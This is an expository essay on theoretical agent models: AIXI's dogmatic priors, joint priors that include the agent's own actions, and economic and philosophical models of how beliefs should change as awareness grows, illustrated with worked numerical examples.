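Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that some universal priors keep AIXI from ever trying a move it knows perfectly well. Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever at each step, and measure its long-run reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Start with any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent pulls left, but gives no reward ever again once it has pulled right. Now take a small number ε and combine the two:

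ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

Every computable environment still has positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

If ε is 0.01, the weights of ν and ξ are in a ratio of 100 to 1. This ratio never changes while the agent pulls left, because ν and ξ predict the same percepts. If the agent pulls right, it gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. It will keep pulling left as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from the left lever. If the left lever actually gives a reward of 0.3 and the right one 0.9, the agent will keep pulling left and getting 0.3 forever.

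The agent can still predict very well. Each environment keeps at least 1/200 of the weight it had in ξ, so by dominance the total log loss of ξ′ exceeds that of ξ by at most 8 bits. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows but generally not the value of moves it doesn't make.

The agent is aware of the right lever, but has compared it with the left one and given it a low value. Omar would press 01 as soon as someone mentioned it, whereas this agent would learn of nothing it had overlooked if someone mentioned the right lever. The two failures look alike from the outside, since in both cases the agent never makes the better choice.

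Another universal prior in the same paper makes evaluation useless in a different way. For an agent that lives for m steps and has two moves, Leike and Hutter describe a machine that first reads m random bits and then swaps the agent's two moves at every step where the bit is 1. Averaged over all possible values of the bits, every sequence of moves leads to the same predictions, so every policy has the same expected reward and evaluating the sequences gives the agent no reason to prefer one.

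Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Judging a machine by how easily a reference machine can simulate it only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. How far ahead the agent looks also matters. The threat of endless punishment has little effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward, and AIXI does learn to predict sequences when it looks only that far ahead.

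One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes two ways to do this. An agent using BayesExp gathers information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than some threshold amount. With Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Under both methods, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero, which is not true of AIXI in general. But this exploration can be dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp sometimes has to take steps that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful. Although these methods could get the agent to pull the right lever, they choose only among the moves in its alphabet.

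### A move outside the alphabet

After the locksmith adds the third button, Nora's policies are still functions from histories to {0, 1}, so none of them outputs a 2. With two possible percepts, a third move would raise the number of two-step policies from 8 to 27. Each of the 19 new policies uses the 2 somewhere, so Nora cannot find any of them by searching the original 8. A program can print the numeral 2, or a description of a third button, but this does not add a third move to those over which the agent maximises.

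Her prior does not help either, because ξ(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t) has no value at all when one of the moves is a 2. Someone could extend ξ in many ways. In one extension pressing 2 opens the door, and in another it does nothing, yet the two can agree on every string of 0s and 1s. A prior that also predicted the agent's own moves would still be limited to strings in the same alphabet. (In economic models an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes, so a new act there need not involve a new symbol.)

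But Nora may understand the third button quite well. She can see it, and if she watches the locksmith press it and the door opens, she will learn that pressing it opens the door. If her body cannot press it, she lacks an ability, and she makes no mistake by leaving that action out of her comparison. She has an option she cannot consider only if her hardware would respond to a 2 but her decision rule cannot output one. This could happen if an engineer gave her a third finger without updating her software.

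Somebody would then have to enlarge the alphabet and provide a prior for it. Nora would keep the evidence she already has, because every history of 0s and 1s is also a history in the larger alphabet, and she can update the new prior on it. In some learning systems, new actions come from outside. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes a learner that can add states and actions missing from its initial model, and that relies on an expert's advice rather than random exploration to discover them.

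A defender of the completeness argument can reply that the designer should have chosen a richer alphabet. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that large enough sets of inputs and outputs, such as all strings of length 2^32, "serve every need". Even two symbols are enough if there is equipment to decode them. A computer can control a printer, a telescope or a robot arm through the same stream of bits, and somebody who can type can order a third button to be pressed. On this view, a new device requires only a new sequence of existing symbols, and an ideal agent can already evaluate all such sequences.

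This reply works if the agent's outputs can reach the device. If the new arm's motors are on a separate wire that the agent's outputs don't affect, no string of bits will move them unless the agent persuades someone to connect the wire. The agent must also send bits fast enough. Setting 20 joints to one of three positions each requires about 32 bits. At one bit every 128 milliseconds, that takes about four seconds, which is too slow to stop a robot from falling. The agent could send a series of positions in advance, but then it could not react to a stumble.

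A general-purpose channel also gives the agent more to learn. In Hutter's example, an agent that plays tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor has to learn to see and draw as well as to play. The agent may also fail to discover that a spare symbol has started to work. Suppose the symbol does nothing for the first 10,000 steps, and then an engineer plugs in an arm that it operates. The universal prior includes this hypothesis from the start, but specifying when the change happens generally takes about 13 extra bits, which divides the hypothesis's weight by about 10,000. An agent that has tried the symbol many times without effect may never try it again. A message announcing the new arm would help, because AIXI can use instructions in any format that a short program can interpret.

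## Does it help to include the agent's own actions in the prior?

AIXI's prior assigns probabilities to the percepts that follow each action, but not to the actions themselves. A joint universal prior is a distribution over the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. An agent with such a prior would have a probability for every sequence of actions it might take, including sequences it had never considered, so the completeness argument might seem to extend to actions.

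The joint prior is Solomonoff's mixture applied to histories:

ξ_J(a₁e₁…a_t e_t) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(a₁e₁…a_t e_t).

When the prior includes the agent's actions, each hypothesis ν has to predict the agent's moves as well as the percepts. After a history h and a move a, the predicted probability of the next percept e is ξ_J(hae)/ξ_J(ha). This prediction weights each ν in proportion to w_ν ν(ha), so the weight depends on how probable ν made the move. AIXI's weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts.

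This matters most for a move the agent has never made. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, once. The left lever pays 5. The right lever pays 10 if the agent's arm is sound and nothing if it is faulty. The agent gives a weight of 0.99 to its arm being sound and 0.01 to its being faulty. It has always pulled left in similar situations, so it expects to pull right with probability 0.001 if its arm is sound. A faulty arm would swing right half the time.

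With AIXI's kind of prior, the right lever has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. With a joint prior, pulling right is evidence of a fault. The weights become proportional to 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the sound arm and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the faulty one, so the probability of a fault is about 83%. The expected payoff falls to 1.65, so the agent pulls left.

### When the joint prior fails to learn

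Wyeth and Hutter analysed an agent they call joint AIXI, which maximises expected reward using the joint prior's forecasts. They considered an environment in which every percept repeats the agent's last action. AIXI's prior learns this rule whatever actions the agent takes. But for some sequences of actions, the joint prior never learns it, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero.

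No program can generate such a sequence of moves, because the moves and percepts together would then be a computable sequence, which the mixture would learn. The failure also disappears, at least for deterministic environments, when Wyeth and Hutter rescale the forecasts so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. So the original forecasts must go wrong by giving too much probability to the history ending, rather than by favouring the wrong percept. It is an open question whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance.

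Wyeth and Hutter's proof treats joint AIXI's actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Joint AIXI might never choose a harmful sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments. They make this worst-case assumption because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its prior. This is a problem for the completeness argument, because a prior over every computable history leaves out the histories that the agent itself would produce.

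### An agent that can predict itself

The agent's best policy depends on its prior, so adding that policy to the prior may change which policy is best, and the new one may again be missing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) solve this problem for an ideal agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that generates both the agent's moves and its percepts. The mixture of universes contains a self-model, which predicts the next move, and an environment model, which predicts the percept after a given move.

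To include the agent among its own hypotheses, Meulemans and colleagues let the programs that define universes consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle. In one of their two constructions, a new kind of oracle answers questions about the forecasts of the mixture, which itself includes programs that consult the oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists as a mathematical object, though they have to limit how often a program may consult it per symbol. The other construction uses an existing device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the programs' outputs. A program could query a reflective oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random, so that the probability is exactly 1/2.

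Their main results require the prior to give positive weight to the true universe, including the agent, and positive probability to every possible history. Under these conditions, the agent's forecasts converge to the truth. When several such agents interact, each ends up with a policy that is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs closely match what happens.

Including the agent's own actions in the prior can lead to cooperation that standard game theory rules out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise expects a policy drawn independently from the same distribution. With these payoffs,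 an agent cooperates once the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2, because its own cooperation is then strong enough evidence that the other will cooperate.

Both agents defect at first. If half of the independently drawn policies would have defected in the first round, the probability of a copy rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. If 40% would have defected in both of the first two rounds, it rises to about 0.52 after the second, and the agents cooperate from the third round onwards. If the initial probability of a copy is too low, however, they defect forever.

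But the agents have only found a reason to choose a move they could already make. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with a conditional prior can also learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its moves. More generally, an agent that chooses the best policy under a joint prior behaves exactly like one whose conditional prior puts all its weight on a single environment, the joint prior's environment model, and both agents compare the same policies.

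### Moves that do not count as evidence

The faulty-arm problem arises because the agent treats its own choice as a clue about which hypothesis is true. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, keeps a joint prior but forbids this inference. When the agent makes a move, it regards the move as an intervention, something it has imposed on the world. The weight of each hypothesis then depends only on the percepts:

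w(ν | history) ∝ w_ν × ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × …

The factors for the moves are missing, so a move leaves the weights unchanged until the next percept arrives. In the lever example, the sound arm keeps its weight of 0.99, and the expected payoff from pulling right is again 9.9. In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter mention a mixture with the same kind of update and show that it dominates AIXI's prior.

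This correction affects only how hypotheses are weighted against each other. A single hypothesis could describe an arm that moves right 0.6% of the time, usually because of a fault. That hypothesis would still forecast 1.65 for the right lever if the move were left out of the evidence.

Ortega's agent also chooses differently from AIXI. It picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and makes the move that this hypothesis generates for the agent, without maximising anything. The main result concerns imitation, where the world sometimes demonstrates how a sequence continues and sometimes leaves the agent to continue it. The target is how the world would have continued the sequence in the agent's place. If the target is computable, the total divergence between it and the agent's choices is finite over all time. If the target is also deterministic, the expected number of mistakes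 is finite.

The proof uses a slightly narrower class of hypotheses than the usual universal prior does, because a program must be able to approximate each hypothesis's step-by-step forecasts from below.

For the single pull, the agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Expected payoff from the right lever | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIXI | 9.9 | right |
| Joint AIXI | 1.65 | left |
| Ortega's agent | 9.9 | left, with a probability of 99.4% |

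Ortega's agent forecasts that the right lever gives nearly twice as much reward as the left one, but it still almost always pulls left because its most probable hypothesis generates left pulls. Ortega answers this kind of worry by saying that one can teach the agent any computable behaviour, including reward maximisation. An agent that had learned to maximise reward would pull right. Teaching could help Omar too. If he watched other people enter 01 at similar doors, hypotheses that generate 01 would gain weight, and he would probably enter it himself.

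### Predicting an act and having it as an option

With a joint prior, Omar would assign some probability to pressing 01 before any such lesson, perhaps one in a thousand, but he would still compare only 00 and 11. A better self-model would just make him more certain that he won't press 01. AIXI, by contrast, compares every sequence of moves without assigning a probability to any of them. An act is an option for an agent when the agent's decision rule evaluates it and would choose it if it came out best. Assigning the act a probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

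An agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them can even lose an option. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that compare only their next few moves and assume that they will then act as their self-model predicts. Suppose a robot that looks one move ahead is at Omar's door, where the code is almost certainly 01, and could drive away for a sure payoff of 0.1. Its self-model gives a 99% probability that after pressing 0 it would press 0 again. So it values a first press of 0 at 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.97, or about 0.02, and drives away. If it had pressed 0, it would have compared the two buttons again, pressed 1 and opened the door with a probability of 97%. Because it drives away, it never learns that its self-model was wrong about the second press.

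Looking two moves ahead would be enough here. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of moves, there is a universal prior and a computable environment in which an agent that looks that far ahead never converges to the best policy, even though its prior includes its own behaviour. Agents whose planning horizon keeps growing avoid this problem.

An agent that plans fully still has trouble evaluating an act it is nearly certain not to take. If the lever choice recurs, each left pull is evidence against the fault, because a faulty arm would probably have swung right. After three left pulls, the expected payoff from the right lever has risen to about 6.1, so the agent tries it. But if the agent also becomes surer of its habits, so that the probability of a sound arm pulling right halves each time, then right pulls from a faulty arm and from a sound arm become less likely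 at the same rate. The expected payoff therefore stays at about 1.65, and the agent pulls left forever.

If an action has a probability of exactly zero, the forecast of what would follow it is 0/0, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues handle this by taking the limit of models in which every action has a small positive probability, but the result depends on which models are used. Suppose a player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is certain that both players will cooperate, and wonders what would happen if it defected. In one model, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Cooperating then gives a payoff of 2 and defecting gives 1, however small ε is. In another model, the probability ε goes to the case in which only this player defects, so defecting gives 3. If ε is one in a million, the two models make almost identical predictions,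 yet cooperating is best in one and defecting is best in the other, and a player who always cooperates gets no evidence about which model is right.

Including one universe that behaves completely at random is enough to meet the requirement that every history have positive probability. This makes every forecast well defined but doesn't make it accurate. When agents have to learn their rewards from experience, any deterministic policies can be optimal under beliefs that are correct about everything that actually happens. These beliefs can still be wrong about what would follow actions the agents never take, much like the beliefs of the agent with the dogmatic prior.

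### What a joint prior can learn about the agent

A joint prior does let an agent learn things about itself that AIXI cannot represent. If a damaged wire scrambles AIXI's symbols on their way to the motors, AIXI can learn this as a fact about its environment. But AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. If a strong magnet disrupts an agent's choices so that it outputs random symbols, a joint prior lets the agent learn the pattern after passing the magnet a few times and predict it the next time.

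Whether the agent uses this knowledge depends on how it plans. Suppose a short route past the magnet is worth 1 if the agent can steer throughout and 0.3 if its later moves are random, while a longer route is worth 0.8. An agent that looks for the best complete policy ignores its self-model and assumes it will make every later move as planned, so it takes the short route. An agent that looks one move ahead uses its self-model to predict the later moves, so it values the short route at 0.3 and takes the longer one. The same reliance on self-prediction kept the robot from opening the door.

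None of this gives the agent a new basic move. Wyeth and Hutter define their mixtures over fixed finite alphabets. Meulemans and colleagues write each move from a finite set as a bit string, using a code in which every sufficiently long bit string begins with exactly one codeword. If Nora's two buttons have the codewords 0 and 1, no string is left for the locksmith's third button. A designer could switch to 0, 10 and 11, but would then have to rewrite Nora's history in the new code, and her forecasts could change because they depend on the encoding.

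Ortega's construction is the most flexible. The agent and the world write to a single stream of symbols, and a computable rule called a gate determines whose turn it is. An action is whatever the agent writes during its turn, so it can be of any length, and there is no fixed list of actions. But the set-up fixes both the gate and a finite alphabet of symbols. The agent can learn to write a string it has never written before, but only using that alphabet.

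## How do new acts and new outcomes change the space of possibilities?

Joint AIXI and Ortega's agent both use alphabets fixed in advance. Economists who study unawareness often build the list of possibilities from the acts an agent knows about and the consequences she thinks they could have, so the list grows whenever she learns of another act or consequence.

The best-known model of this kind, from Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), defines a state of the world as a function that assigns a consequence to every act. Suppose a patient can take medicine A or medicine B, and each will either work or fail. A state specifies the result of both medicines, including the one she doesn't take, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 states: both work, only A works, only B works, or neither does. In general, m acts and n consequences give n^m states.

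### Acts, consequences and links

Suppose the patient hears of an operation that can also work or fail. This new act brings the number of states to 2³ = 8. The old states did not specify whether the operation works, so each is replaced by two new states, one in which it works and one in which it fails. Karni and Vierø's historical example is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942. Physicists had found a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which people already knew about.

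Suppose instead she learns that a medicine can do lasting harm, which had never occurred to her. Consequences exclude one another in this model, so "harms" is a third possible result, alongside "works" and "fails". There are now 3² = 9 states. The 4 old ones are unchanged, and at least one medicine does harm in each of the 5 new ones.

An agent can also discover a link between an act and a consequence when she already knew of both. When the French tried to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but not that one helped to spread the other. In the model, the states in which bowls spread fever were already in the doctors' state space, with probability zero. Discovering the link gives these states positive probability without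 adding new ones. Karni and Vierø call this unawareness too, so their model doesn't distinguish doctors who had ruled out the link from doctors who had never thought of it.

### Keeping the old ratios

When a Bayesian learns something, some states are ruled out and the rest keep their probability ratios. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, covers the opposite case, in which new states appear. The old states keep their ratios to one another, so the probability of each falls by the same fraction.

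Suppose the patient starts with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four states. She then learns about the possible harm and gives the five new states a total probability of 1/5. The old states share the remaining 4/5 in their old proportions, so each gets 1/5. If she later learned that neither medicine does harm, ordinary conditioning would return each old state to 1/4. A new act doesn't lower the probability of any old state. After she hears of the operation, "both medicines work" is an event containing two states, but its probability is still 1/4.

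Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. Under the main axiom for new consequences, if two bets pay the same as each other in every new state, the agent must rank them as she did before the discovery. Under another axiom, her ranking of lotteries with known odds over the old consequences stays the same. The old consequences therefore keep their utilities, so the model can't represent a discovery that changes how much she cares about a consequence she already knew about.

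The rule does not determine the 1/5. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not fix the probability of new states, and reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not fix the prior either. The comparison is fair, but whether the patient should take either medicine depends heavily on how likely the harm is. An updateless agent that resets its prior after a discovery would also need that probability.

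Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show how to assign probabilities to the new states if the results of different acts are statistically independent. The agent then only needs to know how likely each act is to have the new consequence. Suppose that A does harm with probability 1/9 and B with probability 1/10. The probability that neither does harm is 8/9 × 9/10 = 4/5, which leaves 1/5 for the new states.

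| Result of A | Result of B | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| works | works | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| works | fails | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| fails | works | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| fails | fails | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| harms | works | – | 1/20 |
| harms | fails | – | 1/20 |
| works | harms | – | 2/45 |
| fails | harms | – | 2/45 |
| harms | harms | – | 1/90 |

If a cure is worth 1, a failure 0 and lasting harm −10, each medicine had an expected utility of 1/2 before the discovery. Now A has about −0.67 and B has −0.55.

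Independence also determines the new probabilities when an act is added. If the operation works with probability 0.8, each old state with probability 0.25 splits into one where it works, with probability 0.2, and one where it fails, with probability 0.05. As an example of a new link, a patient who was certain that A works and gave B even odds learns that A fails one time in five. She then assigns 0.4 to both working, 0.4 to only A, 0.1 to only B and 0.1 to neither.

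But the results of different acts are often not independent. If the two medicines share an ingredient, B might do harm only when A does. The new states would then have a total probability of 1/9, and each old state would have 2/9. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of catching HIV from shared needles or from unprotected sex, where both risks depend on how common the virus is. In such cases, the agent also needs to know how the new results correlate with each other and with the old ones.

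### Can a discovery change the old ratios?

Philosophers have tried to extend reverse Bayesianism from states to propositions in general, but the extension faces a counterexample by Anna Mahtani, which Pettigrew (2022) discusses in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*. A guest staying in a flat with his friend Bob, a tenant, hears someone singing in the shower. He thinks it must be either Bob or the landlord, who isn't a tenant, and gives each a probability of 1/2. The probability that the singer is a tenant is therefore also 1/2. Then it occurs to him that there might be another tenant. The extended rule requires "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" to stay equally probable, so he has to give zero probability to the singer being another tenant, even though he has only just thought of that possibility.

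Karni and Vierø's own version avoids this result because it preserves ratios between complete states. The guest's old states are "Bob" and "the landlord". He can give each of them 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

Pettigrew gives another example, against a version closer to theirs. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics assigns probability 1/3 to each of three possibilities, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and assigns 1/4 to each of the four positions, as she would have done had she known about them from the start. She now considers Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. This example seems less convincing than Mahtani's because it relies on dividing probability evenly among whatever categories one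 happens to have. Pettigrew considers the reply that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories, and answers that which political positions count as main categories is itself a political question.

Steele and Stefánsson object that thinking of a new possibility can make old knowledge relevant to the possibilities already considered. In one of their examples, a filmgoer knows that her cinema will show a foreign film, either a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She knows that the owner is simple-minded and likely to choose a film in simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers. Suppose she had thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. If she now gives simple language a probability of 0.9, and thinks that 70% of films in simple language and 30% of those in difficult language are thrillers,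 her probability for a thriller rises to 0.66. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 0.5, because the discovery only split her old possibilities more finely.

A defender can divide this into two steps, first adding the levels of difficulty without changing any ratios and then applying what she knows about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing prompts the second step. They conclude that the ratio between two propositions' probabilities stays the same when the discovery favours neither proposition and the agent's credences about the two, conditional on how things were before, don't change. They don't present this as a substantive norm, since it follows from the conditions by logic alone. The same worry arises for new acts. A patient who hears that surgeons operate on people with her condition may suspect that the medicines often fail, and then she shouldn't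 keep a probability of 1/4 on both working.

Pettigrew also asked whether the usual arguments for Bayesian updating would yield a rule for awareness growth. For new evidence, these arguments all support conditioning. For awareness growth, they come apart and support three different norms:

- *Anything Goes* places no constraint on the new credences. One standard argument asks which plan for changing credences has the highest expected utility by the agent's current lights. But her current possibilities don't specify how her awareness will grow, so she can't calculate the expected utility of any plan.
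- The *Weak Reflection Principle* says that her present credences must be a weighted average of those she might come to have. Pettigrew considers this rather toothless. Someone who gives even odds to Jan's being on the left or the right could plan to lower the probability of "left" to 5/12 if she learns to subdivide the left, and to raise it to 7/12 if she learns to subdivide the right. The average is still 1/2, so the principle allows this odd plan.
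- *Conservatism* says that she should keep all her old credences exactly as they were. The patient's four states already had a total probability of 1, so she would have to give harm a probability of zero.

He concludes that rationality constrains the response to awareness growth much less than the response to evidence.

### None of the above

Under reverse Bayesianism, an agent has to take probability away from the old states because their probabilities added up to 1. She could instead reserve some probability in advance for a catch-all proposition, such as "something else". The usual objection is that she has no principled way to decide how much.

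de Canson argues that this objection proves too little. In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. If he knows that the giver loves experimental literature, he has a good reason to think that the book is probably something else. And many ordinary propositions are just as hard to assign a probability to. A physicist's layman friend may have no idea which of two theories he has only heard named is more likely. de Canson adds that on the orthodox view, the possibilities an agent has credences about must together cover everything that could be true. If he believes anything about novels and poems, he must already have a credence that the book is neither.

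On this view, growing awareness divides the set of possibilities more finely but never expands it. Suppose the recipient gives probability 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to something else. After learning about short stories, he might split the 0.2 into 0.15 for stories and 0.05 for anything else, and the other two numbers needn't change. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "all other ways the world might be" when she can't describe most of them, and they want a model that also fits agents who don't suspect that they are missing anything. Many people do seem to be like that, but this isn't a reason to avoid a catch-all for people who suspect they are missing something.

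Karni and Vierø (2014) later extended their framework to such agents in *Awareness of Unawareness*, by adding an abstract consequence x, meaning "none of the above", to the known ones. With two medicines, there are again 9 states. The patient can describe 4 of them fully, and the other 5 include at least one x. x has a utility, which expresses how much she fears or welcomes the unknown.

Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between an old medicine that has shown no side effects and a new one that did better in trials. Suppose the old medicine works with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails, while the new one works with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2, and has some unknown consequence x with probability 0.1. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1u(x), so she should take the old one if u(x)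 is below −1. She might then bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still refuse to take it. Karni and Vierø point out that an observer could infer from this pattern that she believes in consequences she can't describe. Their earlier model can't explain the pattern because its only consequences are success and failure.

The model allows only some bets, because nobody can deliver an unknown consequence that is never discovered. An act may yield such a consequence, x, only in states where someone discovers one.

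If the patient discovers a new consequence, there are 16 states, of which she can describe 9. The probabilities of the states she could already describe keep their ratios, as before. The probability she leaves for further surprises may rise or fall. Each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. The model allows for both but doesn't predict which will happen. It also doesn't require u(x) to match the utility of whatever she eventually finds.

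### Histories and consequences

The sample space of a universal prior never grows. With two possible percepts, it always contains all 4 percept strings of length two and all 1,024 of length ten, whether or not the agent has thought about any of them. In this respect, an agent with a universal prior resembles de Canson's orthodox Bayesian rather than Karni and Vierø's patient.

A deterministic environment specifies which percepts follow each sequence of moves, much as a state assigns a consequence to each act. With two possible moves and two possible percepts at each of two steps, there are 64 such environments, because the first percept can depend on the first move in 4 ways and the second percept can depend on both moves in 16. A universal prior gives every one of them a positive probability from the start. So Omar doesn't have to split any states when he thinks of pressing 01, and an agent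 that discovers a link doesn't have to raise a probability from zero.

New consequences are less straightforward, because "outcome" has two meanings. In AIXI's framework, an outcome is a history, the full record of moves and percepts. In Karni and Vierø's framework, it is a consequence, something the agent evaluates, such as a cure. A consequence usually corresponds to a huge number of histories, and an agent can have every history in its prior without having grouped them by that consequence.

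Suppose an agent with a universal prior considers a medicine for its patient and sorts the possible histories by whether the patient's fever goes down. The histories in which it does ("works") have a total probability of 0.5, and so do the others ("fails"). Some of the "works" histories, with a total probability of 0.1, include later blood tests that show liver damage. When the agent starts to treat liver damage as a separate consequence, it assigns 0.4 to "works", 0.5 to "fails" and 0.1 to "harms". The ratio of "works" to "fails" falls from 1 to 0.8, although no history has changed its probability. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the ratio at 1 because it treats a new consequence as lying outside all the old ones, but here "harms" was previously part of "works".

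This helps the completeness argument in one way. Karni and Vierø's model leaves the probability of harm open, but an ideal agent can now calculate it by summing over histories, once it has defined the new consequence in terms of percepts. The agent doesn't need to assume independence, since the prior already includes every correlation between the results of different acts. Karni and Vierø argue that adding a catch-all consequence to a model with a fixed set of states doesn't work, because such a model can't assign a probability to discovering something unknown. That objection has less force here because percept strings can distinguish any consequence that shows up in percepts, and the probability of "none of the above" is whatever remains after the agent adds up the probabilities of the histories that fit a known consequence.

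But this agent has grown in awareness without adopting a new hypothesis, just as the job-seeker did in coming to distinguish night work from day work. That counts against the argument's second premise. The agent gained a new way of grouping histories, and it now takes one of those groups into account in its evaluation.

As with Paul's stones, the prior doesn't supply a value for that group. It also doesn't supply one for the histories that fit no known consequence. A designer could set a default for them, which would play the role of u(x), but two designers who use the same universal prior could choose very different numbers.

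## Can a prior over observations supply everything a utility function needs?

A designer can avoid such defaults by assigning a utility to each history directly, instead of first sorting histories into consequences. The wider class of utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter developed for AIXI in December 2025 allows this. Their utility function u assigns a number to every infinite history, and to every finite one in case the interaction stops.

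They require u to be continuous, which means that a long enough opening stretch of a history fixes its utility to within any chosen margin. This guarantees that a best policy exists; without it, there may be none. In their example, an agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first makes a certain move at step t, and nothing if it never makes it. The move is worth 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. Since waiting one more step before moving is always better, no policy is best. Continuity also excludes some goals that sound harmless, such as wanting a lamp to light up at least once, however late, because after any number of dark steps the utility could still be 0 or 1.

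Once u covers every history, it determines how the agent ranks any two of them. Suppose two histories differ only in the colour of one streak on a porcelain plate. Either u gives them different numbers and the agent prefers one, or it gives them the same number and the agent is indifferent. The function has no separate way to represent a difference the agent hasn't thought about.

But this doesn't mean that anybody considered the difference. With two moves and two percepts, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, so a designer has to write a rule rather than a list. One such rule, "the number of shiny yellow stones", gives a value to every history in which Paul collects stones, including histories with dark streaks, even if the designer had never heard of pyrite.

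### Two worlds with the same percepts

Some differences are not differences between histories at all. Suppose a sealed vault contains a diamond in one world and a perfect fake in another. Nobody can ever open it, and no policy leads to different percepts in the two worlds. Let w₁ and w₂ be the prior weights of the programs that generate these worlds. Both programs give any percepts the same probability ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t), so the posterior odds are

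w₁ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t) / w₂ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t) = w₁/w₂.

If the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of the diamond, they will still be 3 to 1 after a million years of observation. Evidence usually makes the choice of universal machine matter less, but here it has no such effect. Another machine might have made the odds 1 to 3, and no observation could favour one machine's odds over the other's. AIXI's mixture, as defined earlier, doesn't contain a separate hypothesis for each world, because its members are the functions ν and both worlds have the same ν.

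A utility function on histories can't distinguish the two worlds either. The moves and percepts are the same in both, so the history is the same and u has the same value. A designer who values the diamond at 10 and the fake at 0 cannot express those values as a function of the history.

The designer can still get the right decisions on average. Suppose the agent could sell the vault for 6. At odds of 3 to 1, keeping it is worth ¾ × 10 = 7.5. A function that gives 7.5 to histories in which the agent keeps the vault and 6 to those in which it sells leads to the same choice. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* generalizes this by replacing a reward the agent can't see with its expected value given the history, which leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. But 7.5 depends on the values 10 and 0 as well as the odds, and the prior supplies only the odds.

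The trick also hides how badly the agent may be doing. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the action that is right under one is wrong under the other. The right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the agent sees the same thing whatever it does. Either action has an expected reward of ½, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1. But the averaged reward is ½ for both agents, so it doesn't show this difference.

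The essay then questions whether anyone should care about such differences. It compares them to the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to how the world behaves. It proposes attaching rewards to "instrumental states" instead. Two situations are the same instrumental state if every policy would lead to the same observations with the same probabilities in both. For any reward function that varies continuously with these states and treats a mixture of them as a lottery, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

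The agent needn't run that experiment often. The essay describes an agent that uses outside levers to make paperclips inside a closed box with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows what is inside but also wrecks it. So the agent keeps the shutter closed most of the time and rarely sees a paperclip, although it could always check. No such check is possible for the vault, so on this proposal the diamond and the fake must have the same value.

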